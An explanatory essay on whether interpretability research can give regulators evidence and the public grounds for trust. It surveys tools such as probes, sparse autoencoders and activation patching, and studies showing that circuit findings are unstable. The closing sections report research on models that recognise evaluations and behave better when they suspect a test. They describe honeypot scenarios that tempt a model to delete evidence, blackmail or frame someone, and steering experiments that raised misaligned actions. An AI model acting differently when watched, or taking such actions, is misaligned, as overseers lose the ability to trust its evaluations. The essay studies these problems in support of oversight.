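# Can interpretability research support AI regulation and public trust?

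## What transparency means in AI and how it could support regulation

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is transparent when people who need information about the system, its developer or its decisions can get it. Demand for this kind of transparency goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumers' credit automatically. Interpretability is a narrower term that refers both to research into how a model works internally and to the degree to which people can understand those workings. Some researchers and policy groups hope that interpretability can give regulators evidence about AI systems and give the public a sound reason to trust them.

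Nobody writes the rules that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, uses to answer a question. Developers choose a design, a body of data and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. When the model processes an input, it computes more numbers, called activations. Weights and activations together are the model's internals. Anyone with access can read all these numbers, but they will learn almost nothing about how the model works from the numbers alone. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. The essay is the best-known plea for interpretability as a matter of public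 policy.

### Four things people call transparency

Suppose a lender builds a machine-learning model to decide on loans. It publishes its lending policy, the kinds of data the model uses, the results of its accuracy and discrimination tests, and the name of the executive in charge. The model then turns down an applicant who asks why, and nobody at the lender knows. Is this lender transparent?

A developer can be transparent through disclosure, which means publishing what it builds, how it tests and who answers for the results. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes such duties for developers of the most capable models. They would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a system card, which is a report on a model's tests and risks at release. They would also have to tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer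 could do all of this without examining a model's internals, just as a lender could publish all its rules without helping an applicant understand its decision.

Understanding how a system works internally is separate from disclosure, and either can exist without the other. A bank that uses a ten-line scorecard understands its system completely and may keep it secret. The lender in the example could hire researchers to work out how its model handles applications in general. They might find that it combines short employment with high card balances into something like a measure of unstable income. The applicant would still have no answer until somebody established whether this computation decided their case and explained this in words they could follow.

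The applicant wants an explanation, which is an account of why the system gave this output, addressed to this person. The lender has not provided one, whatever else it has published, and may be breaking the law as a result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) cites 2023 guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under which a lender that refuses credit because of someone's spending behaviour must name the specific behaviour. Amodei gives mortgage decisions as a case where opacity legally bars the use of advanced models.

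The loan officer who uses the model's score needs different information: what the score means, which applicants the lender tested the model on, how often the score is wrong and when to override it. The EU's AI Act addresses this need by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it properly. An officer can have all this information and still not know why the model refused a particular applicant, much as a doctor who knows a blood test's error rates can use it sensibly without knowing much about its chemistry.

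Interpretability research supplies the understanding directly, may help with the reasons, and has much less to do with the other two. These differences are easy to miss because writers use the same words for different things. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) reserves "transparency" for access to a model's architecture, training data or parameters, and uses "explainability" for human-readable justifications. A legislator who votes for "transparency" expecting to learn how a model works may get only records about it.

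### The tools and the questions they answer

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, describes three lines of work with different aims. One builds models simple enough to understand from the start, such as small decision trees. Another tries to explain why a larger model made a particular decision. The third, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal components and computations that cause a behaviour, and tries to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. Most of the tools below come from this third line of work, but the most common ones in practice do not.

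Input-attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the standard examples, estimate which inputs mattered most for a particular output. To explain a decision on a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on these similar applications. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among inputs such as income and missed payments. In their general form, both methods are black-box, meaning that they need only the model's inputs and outputs. Their explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has produced its output. A developer can rig these explanations. Sengupta and colleagues cite work in which SHAP attributed a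 decision to harmless inputs when it actually depended on a sensitive trait.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, so it requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Researchers pick a concept in advance, such as whether a statement is true, collect the activations that many true and false statements produce, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new statements, the activations carry information about truth. A probe can therefore show that a chosen concept is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

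A probe can detect only the concepts researchers choose to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list a model's concepts without choosing them beforehand. This is difficult because most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers then check which texts activate each entry, or "feature", and label it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. The labels are guesses of varying quality. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Guide to AI Interpretability*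 (2025) describes a feature labelled "word starts with the letter S" that very often failed to respond to "short".

A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. It shows the steps from input to output. In Amodei's example, a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". To test such a claim, researchers can run the model on two versions of a question, copy the activations at one place from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes as expected. The steps need not resemble human ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned to use Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

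Steering means deliberately strengthening or weakening a concept in a model's internals to see how its output changes. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Other researchers compare a model's activations on pairs of texts that differ mainly in one trait, such as sarcasm. They treat the difference as a direction and add or subtract it while the model writes. Unlike a probe, steering gives evidence of cause, but it is imprecise. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that suppressing "toxicity" may also suppress justified confrontation.

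Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and anyone who can see the text can read it without special tools. The text shows the reasoning the model put into words, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, and suggests that such text is unlikely to satisfy legal duties to explain. Compliance is more likely to depend on a reconstruction of the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes.

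Only input attribution is meant to answer the refused applicant's question directly. Engineers and auditors can use the other tools to learn about the model, but someone then has to translate the findings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) calls this translation a critical bottleneck. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" is of little use even to a developer looking for a fault. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and a policymaker needs a summary of how the whole system performs on fairness or compliance.

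### An argument in five premises

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its researchers have looked inside a new model and found no sign of a disposition to deceive. What would have to hold for the regulator to rely on this, and for the public to take comfort from it? The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Findings about a model's internals are true of the model.
2. They add something to behavioural tests, which judge a model only by what it outputs or does.
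3. Outsiders can check the findings, and a rule can say what suffices.
4. Explanations make people rely on AI more wisely.
5. Public trust can respond to evidence of this kind.

An interpretability finding can fail to help a regulator in three ways. First, it can be an artefact of the method that produced it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much claims about circuits change when analysts make different but equally defensible choices, and concluded that such evidence does not yet meet the standard a regulatory filing presumes. Second, a finding can be true but add nothing, if an easier test of behaviour would have shown the same thing. Third, it can be true and useful to the developer's own staff but of no use to a regulator. *Explanation Multiplicity* gives the reason: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Existing laws give those auditors little guidance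 on what to look for, since they mostly set outcomes and leave the method open.

The last two premises concern people rather than models. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people follow the advice more often, whether or not it is right, does not achieve this. Trustworthiness means actually being reliable and honest in the respect for which one is trusted, and evidence supports public trust only if that trust would fall when the evidence is bad. A reassuring picture of a model's insides would not meet this condition if it raised confidence in good and poor systems alike.

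The case for regulation could hold even if the premises about reliance and public trust are false, because a regulator could act on findings that no member of the public ever reads, as aviation authorities act on stress calculations. The case for public trust is more vulnerable because members of the public cannot inspect a model themselves. They depend on the findings being true, on an outsider having checked them, and on their own ability to respond sensibly to them.

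How reliable each premise must be also depends on how evaluators use the finding. If they use it only to decide where to look next, it is enough that such findings are often right. Certifying that a model has no hidden disposition to deceive requires much more, because the search must have missed nothing important.

### The case the advocates make

Developers can test a model for deceit by interacting with it, but Amodei argues that deceit makes outward behaviour unreliable evidence, and compares such tests to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Amodei proposes something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with a model's other weaknesses. As early evidence, Amodei cites an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other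 teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools productively. In April 2025, Amodei expected a reliable scan within 5 to 10 years and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), adds a reason for urgency. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it undermines any test that a model could pass by behaving well only while being tested. When Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Amodei compares the problem to a watch that ticks normally but will break next month, where only someone who opens the case can see the worn part. Anthropic now uses interpretability to audit new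 models before release. This evidence is the most direct support available for the claim that examining internals adds something to behavioural tests, but it comes from a company that, by Amodei's own account, is trying to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

In Washington, the argument has been more about adoption and rivalry than about deceit. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the US government that those who understand how AI works will master it, as companies that understood biochemistry came to dominate medicine. They wrote that research on the internals of reasoning models had focused on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave outsiders no way to study the internals of its own models. They asked for "computational transparency", under which researchers work inside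 a secure facility and can inspect a model's calculations without copying its weights. Bau directs a project that provides such a facility, and two of his three co-authors work for organisations that develop interpretability tools.

The Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, comes closest to an argument about trust. It draws on a warning from the National Security Commission on AI that if systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and the public will not support them. The memo argues that interpretability would instead give "justified confidence", but offers no evidence that findings about a model's internals would have this effect on the public or military leaders. A month later, the federal government took up part of the theme in its AI Action Plan. The Institute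 for Law & AI notes that the plan recommends three actions to advance the science. Breaking Defense quoted the plan's concession that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".

Sengupta and colleagues, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, focus on private governance by auditors, certifiers, insurers and corporate buyers, who need evidence they can act on. An insurer could set a premium after examining how robust a model's safety-critical circuits are, and a buyer could require traceability in a contract. They want developers to design models for such inspection, with permanent logs that tie each decision to internal computations. The proposal is largely a blueprint, and they concede that the tooling and institutional capacity do not exist at scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling story about a model's internals satisfies the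 audit but does not hold up under scrutiny.

The advocates' requests to lawmakers are modest compared with their hopes. Bau and colleagues want research funding and a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, but acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is still difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation want a standard format in which developers report what they understand of their models' internals. Amodei argued in 2025 against requiring companies to perform AI "MRIs", because it was unclear what a law should require them to do. He proposed instead that they disclose how they use interpretability in testing.

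Amodei now favours stricter regulation than he did before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argues that disclosure is no longer enough. He calls for a system modelled on aviation safety, with mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Neither his proposals nor Anthropic's accompanying framework requires anyone to examine a model's internal workings.

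## When a finding about a model's internals counts as evidence

The argument's first premise is that findings about a model's internals are true of the model. Suppose the lender's researchers report that the model refuses applicants who score high on its measure of unstable income. This report is faithful if the measure causes the refusals. It is stable if other competent researchers would reach the same conclusion using other reasonable methods and data. It is reproducible if rerunning the original analysis with the same settings gives the same result. Its coverage is the share of refusals it explains, which could be nearly all or one in ten.

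A finding can have one of these properties and lack another. A script with a bug gives the same wrong answer every time, so its result is reproducible but unfaithful. If every team relies on probes, they may all conclude that a model bases its decisions on age when it represents age but never uses it. Their conclusion would be stable but unfaithful. If a model does the same job in two places, one team may find the first place and another team the second, so their reports differ even though both are faithful.

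### Activation patching

Researchers support most claims about circuits with activation patching, which means copying activations between two runs of a model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". Researchers run the model on this clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on a corrupted version, for example by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer identify the landmark. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. If this restores the answer "Paris", the component carries information that the answer depends on.

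To measure how far the answer comes back, researchers often use the logit difference. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 4.0 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 3.2 in the patched run. The corruption opened a gap of 3.5 and the patch closed 2.7 of it:

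(3.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.7 / 3.5 ≈ 0.77

The component restores 77 percent of the gap, but another component might restore 77 percent too, so the result does not show that this one is responsible for 77 percent of the behaviour. It also does not show that the component is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows what is necessary for it. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has a backup.

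The choice of metric can change which components look important. Zhang and Nanda showed this on a much-studied task for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found two components that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured effects by the probability of the right answer. Corrupting the input had already cut that probability to about 0.03, so a component could lower it by at most 0.03, which was too little to stand out. They found both components when they used the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", which has no lower limit.

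The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the results. When the researchers altered the second "John", patching missed most of the three components that copy the answer to the output. When they altered "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They also studied where the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Corrupting the prompt with random noise produced a peak in the early-middle layers two to five times as high as swapping in a different landmark did.

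Once researchers have assembled the important components into a circuit, they disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They report the result as a faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, identified six choices in the design of such tests, including whether to disable whole components or single connections, and what to put in place of the missing activations. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices, and the scores were highly sensitive to them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the effect of one choice. Most studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component. This raised a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections that the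 search had selected. Readers can therefore learn little from a developer's claim that a circuit is "faithful" unless the developer also describes the test.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Pravin Mahale combined such choices systematically and recorded what each combination would lead an analyst to tell a regulator. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was the one with John and Mary. Mahale varied seven things:

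- the objective for ranking connections
- the way of disabling them
- the corrupted prompts
- the metric
- the threshold that decides how large a circuit to keep
- the wording of the prompts
- the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis. A fixed program then described each circuit in a short statement modelled on the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Each statement indicated whether the behaviour arises mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components take part.

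Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of those 7,561 picked at random gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time, out of a possible maximum of 88.9 percent, since only nine different statements occurred. The most common statement (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5 percent) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. An auditor who received both would have incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in the same model. The median pair of circuits behind the statements shared only 4 percent of their combined connections.

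Mahale then checked how much of the disagreement would disappear if everybody agreed on one of the choices, and compared the circuits with random ones.

| What stays the same | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| The way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| The metric | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size, with a statement about layers only | 27.1% |
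| The size, with random circuits instead of discovered ones | 42.3% |

Most of the headline figure therefore comes from analysts keeping circuits that range from 10 to 10,000 connections. About one in four pairs of equal-sized circuits still disagreed. Random circuits disagreed more often, so the method does find something, but it is a poor basis for a legal filing. A regulator cannot simply prescribe a size, because nobody knows which size is right.

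Some features of the study's design make the result look worse than a careful analyst's would. A third of the surviving analyses kept only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits around that size gave the right answer on only about half the prompts, and few analysts would submit one as evidence. The threshold rule also discarded 52 percent of the combinations unevenly, so one of the four metrics accounts for about half of those left. The most important limitation is that the study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a second small model but had not run it when the paper appeared.

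The paper's decision rule for standards bodies could remain useful after its numbers are out of date. A developer would list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then run every combination of these choices and report the share that yields the most common statement. If the regulator tolerates 20 percent disagreement, this share must be at least 80 percent. GPT-2 small fails this test because its share is 41.1 percent.

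The rule spares the regulator from deciding which method is correct, but the share depends on how many versions of each method are on the list, and the developer draws up the list. Ten near-copies of a favourable method would raise the share without adding any evidence, and Mahale does not resolve this problem. The rule also measures only stability. If all the published methods have the same flaw, they can all support a false statement.

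### When many explanations fit equally well

Two circuit diagrams can look different and still describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave models the task of copying a word from earlier in the text. They kept the search algorithm fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the circuits for rare words had a different structure from those for common words. But the connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished them.

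If that holds generally, a high rate of disagreement may show only which of many equivalent diagrams an analyst happened to draw. Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not equivalent, because they got different prompts right. After correcting for chance, their agreement was close to zero. The results for the largest circuits weaken this reply. Those circuits answered about 95 percent of prompts correctly and agreed with each other on 92 percent, so their low chance-corrected agreement means only that their few errors fell on different prompts. But the objection still leaves regulators with a problem. If a search returns one of many interchangeable diagrams, a filing that uses a single diagram to locate a behaviour gives a location that depends on which diagram the search happened to return.

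The reason so many diagrams fit is easiest to see in a network small enough to examine completely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of which logical operations its neurons perform. The total is more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another, and all of them pass the usual tests. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once.

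Statisticians call a problem like this non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence fits more than one answer and more evidence of the same kind will not settle which is right. The findings are also subject to ordinary sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that even exact patching scores vary widely from one prompt to the next, and that the fast approximations researchers use in practice add more noise. It recommends that researchers repeat the circuit search on resampled data and publish how much the circuit changes.

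Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that it doesn't matter if several explanations are valid, as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps someone control it. An engineer who wants to correct the XOR network can use any of the 85 circuits that works. A regulator often can't treat such explanations as interchangeable. For example, tests of the lender's model might support two explanations equally well, one that it relies on unstable income and another that it relies on the applicant's neighbourhood. Both predict the same decisions on the data so far, but a court might treat the first as lawful and the second as discrimination.

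### Dead salmon and other illusions

Amodei compares interpretability to an MRI scan, but analyses of MRI scans can produce false findings. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. Some activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could to some extent tell positive reviews from negative ones. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can find the sentiment even when the network has learned nothing about it.

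Researchers can guard against false positives with a null baseline, where they run the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism. If the result is just as good there, the original result is not evidence of the mechanism. Such baselines take little compute, since 20 randomised networks are enough for a test at the usual 5 percent significance level.

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in such comparisons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they held part of the network at or near random values. The restricted versions scored almost the same as the normal ones, both for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for the ability to edit a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder's features are meaningful. The result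 does not show that normal autoencoders' features are meaningless, because the restricted versions could still learn with their remaining parts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar result.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 features they had chosen, so that they could count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version of the test, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. The features the autoencoders recovered were almost all among the most frequent, which suggests that a search using autoencoders could miss a disposition that a model rarely shows.

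Researchers use interventions to separate causes from correlations, but interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a tiny network in which one neuron carries information but has no influence on the output, while another could influence the output but is normally dormant. Patching a direction that combines the two moves the information into the dormant neuron, and the output changes just as if researchers had patched the neuron that normally determines it. To check for this, researchers can remove the part of the direction that has no influence on the output and patch again. If the effect disappears, the original result was probably an illusion.

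In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigate why, in published results, copying a small part of a model's internal state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. In one study, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8 percent, while the whole state scored exactly 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of the separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. With invented numbers, if the whole state moves the answer by 10 points and one part moves it by 13, the rest must move it back by 3. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the part isolates the concept more cleanly, though many researchers would read it that way. A search method that rewards large effects will favor parts whose effects are offset by the rest of the state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only what the method rewarded, most of the excess disappeared.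 They recommend copying the whole state at the same place and reporting that effect next to the effect of the part.

### Two accounts of one mechanism

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same kind of network differently. The networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects (five objects have 120). Given two permutations, the network outputs the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

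According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), such a network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and picks the permutation that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argues that the network instead sorts permutations into families called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and that its neurons raise or lower its confidence in whole families at a time.

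*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the weights and found that the neurons fit both descriptions. The matrices permute a small, fixed set of vectors, which produces the coset pattern. Both earlier studies had described single neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account left the multiplication itself unexplained. The coset account was compatible with many settings of the weights, including some that would perform badly.

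To compare the explanations, the researchers turned them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to take such shortcuts. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The program they built from the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, and they could get no useful guarantee from the matrix account either. Their own account guaranteed close to 100 percent accuracy for about half the networks, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for the other half, but in many of those cases they could identify where the network departed from their explanation. Researchers rarely measure how much an explanation covers and publish its gaps, as they did here.

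Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that had supported the coset account on a network for which that account could not be true. The results again favored the coset account. Passing an intervention test is therefore weaker support for an explanation than it appears, though failing one can still refute a wrong explanation. The main fault in the original work was that each team presented a partial description as the whole algorithm, although *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls the two conclusions contradictory. Settling the matter took a third team, a network with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely, and an auditor of a commercial language model has none of these advantages.

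### How much researchers can repair

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes to make this kind of checking routine. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, where they could keep revising them after publication. Experts would draw guidelines from this material, and a tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Early examples include testing every method on random networks, reporting results on full or random samples of data, and following every probe with an intervention. The proposal is modelled on the reporting standards for gene-expression experiments in biology and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence. The paper also warns that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should trust the audits until they have been tested in practice.

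A shared protocol can make a finding reproducible without making it more faithful. If Mahale's analysts had agreed on a metric, they would still have disagreed in 59.4 percent of pairs. Agreeing on every choice would have eliminated the disagreement, but only because they would all have run the same analysis. Researchers have reason to trust a protocol when it gives the right answer on networks whose mechanism they already know, such as those that Bayat Makou and colleagues built to check their own tests. Few methods have been calibrated this way.

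Narrower claims help more if they state only what the experiment tested. For example, "On these prompts, weakening this direction halves the rate of false statements, and weakening random directions does not" can be true even if thousands of circuit diagrams fit the model. Making a claim vaguer does not help. When Mahale reduced the statement for people affected by a decision to two possible versions, 39.5 percent of pairs still differed, and the highest possible figure was about 50 percent. Researchers can also keep only the connections that turn up in most repeated searches, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the data behind it change within set limits. Such a guarantee would not cover the choice of metric, which mattered far more than the sample of prompts in *Explanation Multiplicity*.

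Almost all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than those that regulators worry about most. GPT-2 small is seven years old, and the largest language model in these experiments, Llama-3-8B, is small by current standards. The problems might shrink in larger models, since training the small logic networks on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, but they might also grow, since wider networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problems to disappear in larger models has to show why, which seems right for findings used as evidence in legal filings.

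Researchers who use baselines and interventions and fully report their analytic choices can make a good case that a particular change inside a model has a particular effect on particular inputs. Such a finding may be enough to direct further tests before a release. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". A circuit-level explanation of that logic would also need to be stable and cover most of the behaviour. None of these studies achieves both for a language model.

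## What looking inside a model adds to testing its behaviour

Behavioural tests are usually cheaper than studies of a model's internals, and their results are easier to interpret. Looking inside is therefore worth a regulator's attention only if it can reveal faults that such tests miss. The most likely fault of this kind is that a model behaves well only when it is being tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with a similar fault. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, without examining the software. Evaluators of AI models can likewise make their tests more realistic, so internals matter most where a realistic test is impossible or the model detects that it is being tested.

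### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic uses staged scenarios called honeypots to test whether a model would misbehave when nobody is watching. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been passing its company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan could uncover this, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Current models often suspect a set-up, as a careful human reader would.

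In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of behavioural tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The scenarios tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic explained that Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test, and that the scenarios were so alike that it had probably recognised the rest as tests even when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a similar real situation.

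When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if that recognition changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internals can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Evaluators therefore need to know both whether a model recognises a test and whether it would act differently if it did not.

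When a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can count how often it mentions being tested. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.8, and says the models did not always put this awareness into words.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites a report by OpenAI that problems are harder to spot in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that a model is hiding anything. But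 when models had to write out the steps of a hard problem, a reader could expect to see some of the thinking behind a harmful plan. As readers can rely on this less, the case for white-box methods grows stronger, even if the methods do not improve.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers first asked whether training had made the model more alert to being tested. They gave an early snapshot and the final model the same scenarios and used sparse autoencoders to see which features had become more active. Features they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among the ten whose activity increased most on the honeypot scenarios. For those scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the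 model's own remarks about a test could not have caused the increase.

They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. For each possible next word, they took the score from each model and computed:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

At α = 0, the amplified model is the same as Sonnet 4.5, and at α = 1 it doubles the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4 gave the word "test" a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gave it 3, the amplified model would give it 5 at α = 1. The amplified model mentioned tests earlier and more often than Sonnet 4.5, sometimes on prompts where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests that signs of a test can affect a model too weakly to show up in its text.

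For the main experiment, the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent being in a test. Ten were autoencoder features. They made the other four from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction as it responded to 100 honeypot prompts, and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting the evidence.

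The researchers needed comparisons to interpret the counts, so they also ran Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 unaltered, steered Sonnet 4.5 along ten randomly chosen features, and repeated the whole experiment on an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5.

The unaltered model mentioned a test in over 80 percent of its responses and took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Some of the suppressions also led to misaligned actions, usually on 1 to 5 percent of prompts and at most on 8 to 9 percent. Suppressing the random features led to none. Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests and got weaker results.

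| Test | Unaltered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
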